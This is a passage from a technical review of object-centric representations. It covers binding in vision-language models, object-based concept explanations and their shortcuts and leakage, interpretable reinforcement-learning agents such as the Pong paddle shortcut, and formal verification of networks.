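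To find out where the interference arises, they encoded the original and the blacked-out image separately and combined the vectors before passing them to the language model. One version used the vectors for the relevant objects from the original and those for the background from the blacked-out image. The other did the reverse. The last row of the table shows the result for the blacked-out image alone.

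| Vectors taken from the blacked-out image | POPE, Qwen | CV-Bench, Qwen | CV-Bench, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 79.3 | 64.7 |
| Objects only | 79.1 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
| Background only | 81.5 | 80.5 | 65.2 |
| Objects and background | 81.9 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

With Qwen on POPE, replacing only the background vectors gave 2.8 of the 3.2 points gained from the full blackout. The encoder had still computed the object vectors with the whole scene in view, so much of the interference must arise later, when the language model processes the object and background vectors together. On CV-Bench, which has many questions about spatial relations, the two kinds of replacement differ by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, so they give little evidence of where the interference arises.

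Dey and colleagues conclude that these failures arise primarily within the language model. The POPE result supports the idea that the language model contributes, but the detector complicates the comparison because the black area indicates where it found something. If it found nothing, most or all of the image presumably turned black, which is a strong hint when the question is whether a remote control is present. Blacking out the same amount of each image regardless of the question would show how much black areas alone affect the answers, and using a detector that sometimes pointed to the wrong object would show how much the model relies on the hint.

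The researchers also tried removing the irrelevant vectors altogether. This helped more on POPE than blacking out the image did, but it did worse on CV-Bench. They attribute the worse result to the removal disrupting the spatial layout.

### How language models link properties to things

The strongest evidence that networks use a binding signal comes from work on language models, where an "object" is an entity that a text mentions. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, studied how a model keeps track of facts such as "Alice lives in Shanghai" when the text also mentions other people and places. According to Assouel and colleagues, who summarise this work, the model adds a vector called a binding ID to the representations of both the entity and its property. In simplified form:

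Alice: f(Alice) + b₁  Shanghai: f(Shanghai) + b₁

Bob: f(Bob) + b₂  Paris: f(Paris) + b₂

Here f stands for what each word contributes by itself. The IDs only mark that Alice and Shanghai belong together, so if a researcher swaps b₁ and b₂ on the cities, the model should place Alice in Paris. Researchers have produced systematic errors of this kind by editing the IDs. Later work suggests that the IDs reflect order. If a text lists the contents of boxes A, B and C, the model finds what is in box B by looking up the second item.

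Text makes part of the problem easier, however, because names are already separate words and the model doesn't have to find where one entity ends and the next begins. The results show how a network can link properties to the right entity, but not how it might divide an image into objects.

Assouel and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B, which uses position in the image instead of order in the text. To find the attention heads that carry position, they used pairs of images showing the same two objects in swapped places. A partial caption named object A, so the model had to describe object B in both images. They then copied a head's output from the run on one image into the run on the other. If the head carried B's features, the model should still describe B. If it carried B's position, the model should describe A, which occupied that position in the second image. Copying the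 output of heads in layers 18 to 21 made the model describe A. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then retrieved the colour and shape found at that position.

This explains why swapping position codes between two objects switched the model's answer. The researchers computed each code by averaging the difference between the attention keys at two positions over many images. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one object, so the effect is unlikely to come from accidentally transferring an object's colour.

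The same position codes help to explain the model's mistakes. On a four-by-four grid, its accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinctive but 59% when many shared a colour or shape, and the codes were weaker in the repetitive scenes. Replacing the internal state at layer 18 with the average state from distinctive scenes with the same target position raised accuracy on the repetitive scenes from 59% to 70%. On a three-by-three grid, the same replacement raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for distinctive objects. Because the inserted state specifies which position to describe, these gains show that later layers depend on the code, but they do not explain why crowded, repetitive scenes weaken it.

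Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, extended the test to five models and asked where the position information comes from. They took the model's state at the last word of the question when it was shown a second image, and copied it into the model's run on the original image. Suppose the question about the second image concerns the third square, which is black. In the original image, the correct answer is red and the third square is blue. Copying the state at layers up to 19 leaves the answer red. Copying it at layers 20 to 22 changes the answer to blue, so the state carries a position at those layers. Copying it at later layers changes the answer to black, so by then the state carries the colour itself.

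Information about where an object is comes from two sources. The language model forms spatial codes on the objects' vectors, but most of the information comes from the vision encoder and is not confined to the objects. A linear probe was trained to tell from an object's vectors whether the object came first, second or third. It also gave consistent answers on the surrounding background, in strips aligned with each object. Strengthening this signal across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on COCO photographs. Deleting the vectors for an object's own patches would therefore leave some of the information about where it was.

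Two other studies place binding at different points. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report, based on interventions, that models attach spatial codes to the representations of words and then reason with those codes, and that video models do something similar for time. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports that binding develops in stages within the visual part of a vision transformer trained to take a question as input. These findings needn't conflict, because the models differ and each may bind at more than one stage.

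Dey and colleagues found signs that slots make this job harder, even though slots deliver objects already separated. On 197 photographs with questions about spatial relations, they measured how well the language model's internal state tracked the position of the object in question. The correlation peaked at about 0.25 in layers 21 to 24 with patch features, but stayed below 0.13 and appeared later with slots. This fits the poor performance of slots at locating objects, but it is only a correlation. Testing whether the language model handles slots in some other way would require swapping codes between slots, as Assouel and colleagues did between patches.

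## Do explanations built from objects show why a model decided?

Interventions can show what a network used, but they require access to its internal states. Several groups have instead built classifiers that give an explanation with every answer, such as "class 1, because of the large cube and the large cylinder". On ordinary photographs, such an explanation is hard to check because nobody knows what the model relied on. One solution is to plant a shortcut in the training images and see whether the explanations reveal it.

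### A planted shortcut

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, did this with CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

| Class | Rule | Shortcut in the training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
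| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the cube can be any colour and the sphere can be metal or rubber. A model that does well on the validation images but badly on the test images has therefore probably learned the shortcut. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts.

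Visual explanations are usually heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. This works when the model's shortcut is separate from the object, such as a watermark in the corner. But a grey cube's color and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights the cube doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Stammer and colleagues built a system that uses Slot Attention to turn an image into a table, with one row per object and columns for values such as "large", "cube" and "grey". A second network predicts the image's class from the table. Integrated gradients then scores each cell's influence on the prediction, so the explanation can show that "grey" mattered in the cube's row. To correct the model, a user marks which cells should matter, and further training penalises any difference between those marks and the scores.

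For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary image classifier and corrected its heatmaps in a similar way, using masks of the relevant objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Image classifier, heatmaps corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
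| Object table | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Object table, cells corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The object table didn't prevent the model from learning the shortcut, but it made the shortcut easier to correct. On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the table's cells added 9.6 points on the test images, compared with 0.4 for correcting the heatmaps. On CLEVR-Hans7, the two corrections helped about equally (4.0 and 4.8 points).

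Stammer and colleagues simulated the user in these experiments and supplied the true class rules as feedback, so the results show what a perfect correction can achieve, not whether a person would notice the shortcut. They also tried a simpler correction that a person might make, telling the model never to use the colour grey. This raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The three classes are the same size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied by several points between runs, but the simple rule seems to have improved accuracy on class 1 while reducing it on the others.

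The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. The researchers pretrained Slot Attention with labels for every object's properties, which is why the "grey" column represented the color grey. The image classifier never received those labels.

### Naming the objects in photographs

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* extends this approach to photographs without requiring new labels for objects or concepts. A pretrained detector proposes boxes that may contain objects. The system discards boxes that are tiny, nearly as large as the photograph, or have low confidence scores. When two boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the higher score. It then crops the photograph to each remaining box, up to a preset number, and resizes the crops.

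Next, SpLiCE, a method based on CLIP, describes each crop and the whole photograph with a few words from a large vocabulary, each with a strength. The system combines these descriptions into one list of numbers, from which a linear layer computes a score for each class. Only this layer needs training, and a user can read off how much each word contributed.

The researchers tested the system on COCOLogic, which sorts COCO photographs into ten classes using logical rules about the objects in them. The rules use "and", "or", "not" and counting, so recognising one kind of object isn't enough.

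| Source of the concepts | Accuracy on COCOLogic |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 58.8% |
| Whole photograph, with as many active concepts as the object version | 60.0% |
| Whole photograph and objects found by SAM | 62.4% |
| Whole photograph and objects found by Mask R-CNN | 68.8% |

Most of the improvement depended on the detector. Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO's labelled objects, and COCOLogic's classes are computed from those same labels, so the detector had learned to find the objects that determine the right answer. With SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, the advantage over the second row shrinks from 8.8 points to 2.4. In both cases a model outside the classifier finds the objects, so an explanation that mentions two dogs doesn't show that the classifier learned to tell one dog from another.

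Adding the objects' descriptions together loses track of which object had which property, as the paper acknowledges, and this brings back the binding problem. Placing the descriptions end to end avoids this, but it generally scored lower than adding them or taking the highest strengths. The paper attributes the lower scores to the much longer list.

Even when the descriptions are placed end to end, a linear layer can't always use the information about which words describe the same object. Suppose one scene has a red square and a blue circle, another has a blue square and a red circle, and the objects can appear in either order. If every correct word has a strength of 1, then across the two orders each scene uses "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" once in first place and once in second place. Both scenes therefore have the same total score, so no weights can put both orders of one scene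 above a threshold and both orders of the other below it. A single concept for "red square" would solve the problem, but this works only for combinations in the vocabulary.

The paper supports its claims about interpretability with example photographs. In one, the description of the whole image already includes "pelican", and the crops show that there are two pelicans. This detail is useful, but it doesn't establish that people understand the classifier's decisions better.

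### High ratings for a weaker model

In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) asked people about the explanations their system, OCEAN, produces. OCEAN classifies an image through a cooperative game between two networks, and the record of the game is the explanation. The networks take turns picking a slot and naming a class. In one version, the game ends when both name the same class with more than 70% confidence, usually after two or three turns.

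The part of each player that names the class receives only the slots picked so far, so a slot that nobody picked can't directly affect the answer. The researchers therefore call the explanation faithful. However, the part that picks slots processes all of them before the game begins, and the record of picks doesn't show why the players picked each object. For example, this part could learn to pick the cube first when there is a metal sphere elsewhere and second when there isn't. The order would then pass on information about a sphere that never appears in the explanation.

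In the survey, participants tried to guess the model's predicted class from the explanation alone. They also rated six statements about each kind of explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other methods were LIME, which changes parts of an image to estimate how much each contributes; Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps from gradients; and Gradient SHAP, which also uses gradients.

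| Explanation | Average rating | Correct guesses, Multi-dSprites | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | 4.0 | 92% | 100% |
| Grad-CAM, image classifier | 3.8 | 73% | 96% |
| Gradient SHAP | 3.4 | 65% | 100% |
| Grad-CAM, slot classifier | 3.2 | 85% | 81% |

The paper doesn't report how many people took part. If every percentage is based on the same number of answers, there were at least 26 answers, but each person may have given more than one. The paper also doesn't report margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the half-point lead over LIME is.

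OCEAN's accuracy was much less impressive than its ratings. The next table shows accuracy in per cent on images with the shortcut and on test images without it. The slot classifier receives all the slots at once and produces no explanation.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, with shortcut | CLEVR-Hans3, without | CLEVR-Hans7, with shortcut | CLEVR-Hans7, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 78.5 | 52.6 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
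| Slot classifier | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Image classifier | 93.1 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

OCEAN, the model with the most popular explanations, therefore relied heavily on the shortcut in CLEVR-Hans3. The survey did not include that dataset, so participants never rated its explanations for the case where it lost the most accuracy.

An inaccurate model can still be explained faithfully, and a faithful account of its bad reasoning would be valuable because it would show what to fix. But OCEAN presents its evidence as pictures of objects, so a user who sees that it picked a large grey cube still can't tell whether the colour mattered. Stammer and colleagues found the same ambiguity in heatmaps. To remove it, an explanation has to separate each object's properties as well as the objects themselves.

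Teoh and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy partly to slots that mix size, colour and shape. This mixing can't be the whole reason if their slot classifier, which also works from slots, lost only one point.

One of the six survey statements was that the explanation would help the participant identify errors or biases. This was the statement most relevant to finding shortcuts, and OCEAN's lead nearly disappeared on it, with a score of 4.3 to LIME's 4.2. These ratings measure only what participants believed, because nobody asked them to find an error.

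The guessing task is better evidence than the ratings, but it was too easy on CLEVR-Hans7, where three of the five methods scored 100%. When a model is right, anyone who knows the class rules can guess its answer by looking at the objects. OCEAN's records also include the classes the players named, which would reveal the answer unless the researchers hid them.

### Arguing from earlier cases

Another way to explain a decision is to cite similar cases. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses Slot Attention to find the objects and small networks, trained on labelled properties, to describe them. The system stores training examples as cases, each a list of features with a class. A more specific case can attack a less specific one that has a different class, because it describes an exception. Given a new image, the system dismisses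 every case that includes a feature the image lacks.

Suppose the new image contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the default answer is class 0. One stored case contains a large cylinder and belongs to another class, so it attacks the default. A second case contains both a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class 0, so it attacks the first case. A third case also counts against class 0, but it is dismissed because it includes a small sphere, which the new image lacks. The answer therefore stays class 0, and the user can follow the argument for it.

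On CLEVR-Hans3, the case-based system scored 75.6% with the shortcut and 75.1% without it. A rerun of the object-table model fell from 98.9% to 82.4%, but was still more accurate. The researchers credit argumentation with learning more general rules. The choice of features could also explain the result, because the system works with selected combinations such as "small sphere". If no selected feature includes the cube's colour, the system can't use that shortcut.

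The arguments may also be too long to follow. According to the paper, people struggle to interpret a large set of cases, and its largest model used more than 900.

Accuracy is hard to compare across these papers because the same kinds of baseline score very differently. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 with the shortcut and then without it.

| Source | Image classifier | Slot classifier |
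|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | 99.6%, 70.3% | – |
| Teoh and colleagues | 93.1%, 60.9% | 86.6%, 85.6% |
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 59.0%, 48.7% | 55.0%, 53.0% |

The shortcut makes the validation images easy, so an image classifier that gets only 59% of them right has probably trained poorly. The slot classifiers differ by more than 30 points. OCEAN clearly lost accuracy without the shortcut, but an ordinary slot classifier may not resist the shortcut as well as Teoh and colleagues found.

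### Concepts that carry extra information

All of these systems except OCEAN explain decisions with named concepts, and the explanation is complete only if each concept carries no more information than its name suggests. Suppose a bird classifier gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the final layer could use the difference to identify the species, which researchers call concept leakage.

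Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)  and  I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

I measures how much information two variables share, Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the class. In the first form, the representation contains more information about the class than the true concept does. In the second, it contains more information about another concept, Cⱼ, than the true concept does.

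In an explanation built from objects, the other concept may belong to a different object or to the background. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* uses rectangular crops, so a crop of a cow usually includes some grass, and the concepts for that crop may carry information about the grass.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe what is in each image, and retraining the model. If the model classifies images only through the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. Any accuracy above that indicates leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. If those concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 88%,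 the leakage is 8 percentage points.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model whose list lacks "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets through another way. Object-based systems face the same problem. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (2026) reports that the bottleneck in its slot-based system filters out fine detail, which can reduce accuracy on highly textured images.

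Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a concept model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions, whether or not the concepts leak. That seems wrong if the aim is to explain the model rather than the world. If the final layer receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong because they leave out necessary information. With leakage, the listed concepts explain only part of the answer.

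Espinosa Zarlenga mainly tests whether leakage is harmless by checking whether correcting the concepts still improves the answers. Corrections should improve the answers if the model's extra, unnamed numbers contain whatever the concepts miss about the class (sufficiency) and information about each named concept stays in that concept's own representation (localisation).

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions are not enough. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

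Correcting a concept can make a right answer wrong. Suppose the class depends only on whether the image contains a cube, and the "cube" concept is wrong in 10% of images. The final layer also receives an unnamed number z, which is 1 in exactly those images, and it reverses the concept whenever z is 1, so every answer is right. If a user corrects the concept in one of those images, the final layer still reverses it, and the answer becomes wrong. The explanation doesn't include z, so the user would wrongly conclude that the error comes from how the model uses cubes.

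In practice, users correct only a few concepts at a time. Training a model to predict well when all its concepts are corrected did not reliably prevent partial corrections from making its predictions worse. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept worsens the prediction. Combining the two kinds of training substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections while preserving accuracy.

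### Right answers from wrong concepts

A concept may also mean something different from its name. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its training labels say only whether to stop, the network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and still make the right decision every time. The researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It becomes dangerous if an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency uses the same concepts.

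On CLEVR-Hans, the model of Stammer and colleagues recognised grey cubes correctly but learned the wrong rule about them. A reasoning shortcut differs because the model may apply the right rule to the wrong concepts, which makes the explanation itself misleading. For example, a user would read "stopped because of a red light" when the model had detected a pedestrian.

There can be many possible shortcuts. Suppose each example has three switches, and the label indicates whether an odd number of them are on. There are eight combinations, four odd and four even. The network can read each combination as any of the four with the same label, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to get every label right, and in only one of them does it read all the switches correctly.

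Processing each switch separately with the same function removes this freedom. Such a function can only keep a switch's value, flip it, or always give "on" or "off". Only keeping the value gets every label right, because flipping all three switches turns an odd number of "on" switches into an even one. In experiments by Marconato and colleagues, models without separate processing learned a reasoning shortcut in all runs on the switches and in 83 to 100% of runs on adding two handwritten digits, while models with separate processing never did.

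This is a strong argument for handling objects separately, but it depends on the training data. When the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the models could swap the meanings of odd and even digits and still get the sums right. One model that processed the digits separately had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums but only 0.2 for the digits. F1 scores penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

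Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied models that learn the rule as well as the concepts, which makes many more shortcuts possible. In the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, there are 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. The researchers also proved that, under stated assumptions, if a task has no such shortcuts, any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the concepts.

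They tested these models on CLEVR scenes of two to four objects, using the three class rules of CLEVR-Hans3. A detector cropped the objects, and the models processed each crop separately. The models received no concept labels. Three models reached an F1 score of 0.99 for the class, but only 0.19 to 0.25 for the concepts. The model that received the true rules did hardly better than the two that had to learn them.

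The rules help explain the low concept scores, because they mention only blue and yellow, while the scenes contain eight colours. A model can rename or merge the other six colours in 6⁶ = 46,656 ways without changing any label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which exchanging two concepts leaves every rule satisfied. Separating the objects helps a model group properties that belong together, but it doesn't determine which name the model assigns to each property.

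Labelling the concepts helps but may not be enough. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. On those pairs, a model trained with neither concept labels nor examples of the correct rule scored 0.01. Adding concept labels raised the score to 0.40, and adding both raised it to 0.97.

Systems that take their concepts from a pretrained model such as CLIP are probably less exposed to this problem, because the concept names don't depend on the new task's labels. However, *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* acknowledges that its object-based concepts are easier to examine but do not solve shortcut learning. Neural Concept Binder likewise lets users inspect and revise its learned concepts, so they may notice a mistake.

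### Can people predict what the model will do?

If an explanation shows how a model makes decisions, it should help people predict the model's answers to new inputs, a property researchers call simulatability. *ConSim* (2025) describes a test in which participants learn about the task, study examples of the model's predictions with explanations, and then predict the model's answers on new examples. OCEAN's guessing task was similar, but participants saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess, so they could succeed without learning anything about how the model would treat another image.

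Such studies are hard to run on a large scale, so *ConSim* also uses language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) extends that work and finds that the language models can bypass the explanations. A high score may therefore reflect what the language model can work out about the task without them.

Some studies have examined how people use concept explanations, though not specifically explanations built from objects. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people could change a model's concepts and see how its prediction changed. The experts made fewer changes over time, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were learning how the model behaved. They also said they gave its predictions little weight. Lay people who used accurate models mostly changed concepts to see the effect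 rather than to fix mistakes.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases where a model classified a bird correctly but got some of the bird's concepts wrong. With one of two kinds of AI support, each wrong concept lowered participants' odds of choosing the right bird by about 28%, while with the other kind, wrong concepts made almost no difference. The analysis was exploratory and no case had more than two wrong concepts, but it suggests that visible errors in an explanation can lead people to reject a correct answer.

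CLEVR-Hans3 would suit a stricter test of object-based explanations. Participants could study a model's explanations on the training images, then predict its answer for a large red cube beside a large cylinder. The correct class is 1, but a model that relies on the colour grey will often give the wrong answer. Participants who had understood the model would predict this mistake, while those who had learned only the class rules would answer 1.

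## Does object structure make a network easier to verify?

Verification is more general than using an explanation to check one answer, and researchers use the word in two senses. Some inspect the rule a system uses to choose its actions to see whether it is the one the designers intended. Others try to prove that the output has a certain property for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Object structure helps with both, but mostly in the part of the system after the encoder.

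### An agent that followed the wrong paddle

The clearest case of inspection comes from Pong, an Atari video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that learn to play games by trial and error. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties, and fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. The researchers then train a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree becomes the finished agent. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing a named quantity with a number. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because its distance from the left flag exceeded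 15 pixels.

When the researchers read the Pong tree, they found that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle's position may be more reliable than the ball's.

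Heatmaps of ordinary agents, which learn from pixels, had shown no sign of this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

To test their reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to the level of random play. The researchers corrected the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from their list of objects, so that they had to use the ball. The corrected agents scored 17.5 out of 21 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected ones, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

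The tree suggested the fault, but confirming it required the altered game. Even when every test is readable, a good tree can be very large. Delfosse and colleagues extracted their trees with a method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), in which the tree for Atari Pong needed 769 nodes to play perfectly. A person can follow the path for one situation, but could hardly check every path by eye.

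### Object inputs don't prevent shortcuts

The uncorrected SCoBots had object inputs and still learned the shortcut. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) also points out that reasoning over objects does not break the correlation between the paddle and the ball, and proposes modelling which objects cause which events. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that blacking out everything except the objects can reduce reliance on the Pong shortcut without a list of objects.

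In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar faults using altered versions of 15 Atari games, mostly easier than the originals. People who had practised the original improved on 13 of the 15. Object-based agents coped well with colour changes, but most changes to gameplay lowered their scores considerably. The decision trees held up best of the object-based agents, losing less than 30% on nine games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that object inputs help but are not enough.

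How the inputs describe the objects also matters. Most object-based agents receive absolute screen coordinates. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) instead gave their agents each object's position and velocity relative to the player. The table shows scores in Pong and Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. None of the agents had trained on the altered versions.

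| Agent's input and network | Pong | Pong, opponent hidden | Freeway | Freeway, cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions, simple network | 18 | −19 | 31 | 0 |
| Absolute positions, transformer | 18 | −20 | 31 | 8 |
| Relative positions, simple network | 18 | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Relative positions, transformer | 13 | 14 | 32 | 32 |
| Pixels | 17 | 17 | 32 | 32 |

Agents given absolute positions could no longer cross the road reliably once the cars had stopped, while those given relative positions did no worse in either game. But the relative inputs still include the opponent's paddle, so an agent could still learn the shortcut. The pixel agent also kept its score in Pong, which conflicts with the collapse that Delfosse and colleagues reported. Whether an agent learns this shortcut therefore seems to depend on details of its training, and the type of input isn't enough to establish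 that an agent doesn't use it.

Relative positions guarantee that the agent's input stays the same under any shift of the whole scene. If everything shifts by b, the position of an object at p relative to a player at q becomes (p + b) − (q + b) = p − q. When the picture was shifted in tests on ten games, the pixel agents lost 88% of their performance. The agents with relative positions lost at most about 5%, which Derstroff and colleagues attributed to randomness in the games.

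Readable rules can also make repairs easier. In *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent acts on explicit rules about objects, and each action can be traced to the rules behind it. When one agent kept trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, a single rule to open the cabinet first fixed the problem. A language model proposes these edits, and the system accepts one only if the agent does no worse on a set of protected cases and either does better on the cases the edit targets or does as well on them with fewer wasted steps. The final rules solved all 134 household tasks in a text-based test. Cao and colleagues call the component that makes these checks a verifier, but it tests the agent on selected cases rather than proving the rules correct. *JAXtari* (2026) also supports testing, with editable Atari-style games for object-based agents.

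### What a proof adds

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form of a claim to prove about a network f:

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

P defines a set of inputs, and Q defines what the output must be. A solver searches for an input that satisfies P but violates Q. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the claim. If it finds one, the designers have a concrete failure to study.

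Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong with no opponent. The state is five numbers: the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position. They extracted a 31-node tree and set out to prove that it never misses the ball. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

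The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one condition at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver then proved that the controller never loses. Each run took less than five seconds.

This proof needed exact rules for how the ball moves, which the researchers did not have for the real Atari game. For that game, they computed only how far the reported state could change before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network with the same seven inputs, an existing verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

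A solver could also check for the original Pong fault by testing whether the agent's action stays the same whenever two states differ only in the opponent's position. Deleting the opponent from the inputs guarantees this, provided no other input carries information about the opponent. A list read from the game's memory meets that condition, but a slot for the ball might not, because slots can hold information about other objects.

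### Stating the property over objects or over pixels

Suppose a car's encoder reports a class cᵢ for each object i, its distance ahead dᵢ and its sideways offset ℓᵢ, both in metres. A designer can then write "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" in one line:

if some object has cᵢ = pedestrian, 0 < dᵢ < 20 and |ℓᵢ| < 1.5, then the action is "brake"

If the decision rule depended only on the nearest object, a solver would soon find a counterexample, such as a bicycle parked at the kerb 5 metres ahead and a pedestrian in the road at 15 metres.

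The same property is very hard to write over pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, and P would have to pick out every combination of them that shows a pedestrian in the road. If engineers could write such a definition, they would not need a learned detector. Xie, Kersting and Neider discuss the difficulty of defining stop signs, which vary in position, shape, angle and colour, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

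Xie and colleagues therefore use a second network in place of the definition. They train a detector g to recognise stop signs and try to prove that the driving network f brakes whenever g detects one. In their experiments, f classified traffic signs or handwritten digits, and a separate detector recognised each class. For the traffic signs, the solver proved that every classifier agreed with its detector on every input the detector accepted. For the digits, it found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

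The networks were tiny. The traffic-sign classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each and took images of only 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers suspect that the proofs succeeded because of this low resolution. A detector that rarely output "yes" would also make the claim easier to prove, and one that always output "no" would make it true of any classifier.

Other researchers are working on verification tools. Standard formats for verification problems can refer to only one network at a time, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, which makes it hard to state a claim about a detector and a controller together. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) presents a compiler that accepts claims about several networks. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) lets users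 write claims with everyday concepts and uses CLIP to interpret them. It also calls the size of vision networks a serious obstacle to exhaustive proofs, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still stresses the difficulty of scaling to millions of parameters.

None of these works verifies a slot model, and slots would add new difficulties. The solver that Xie and colleagues adapted handles simple layers whose outputs are piecewise linear, but Slot Attention's products and softmax are not. A full proof would also have to cover all of Slot Attention's random starting values. Slots also come without labels, so a designer who wanted to write "pedestrian" in a claim would need a probe that recognises pedestrians from slots. The probe would again be a learned detector that can be wrong.

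### When the encoder is wrong

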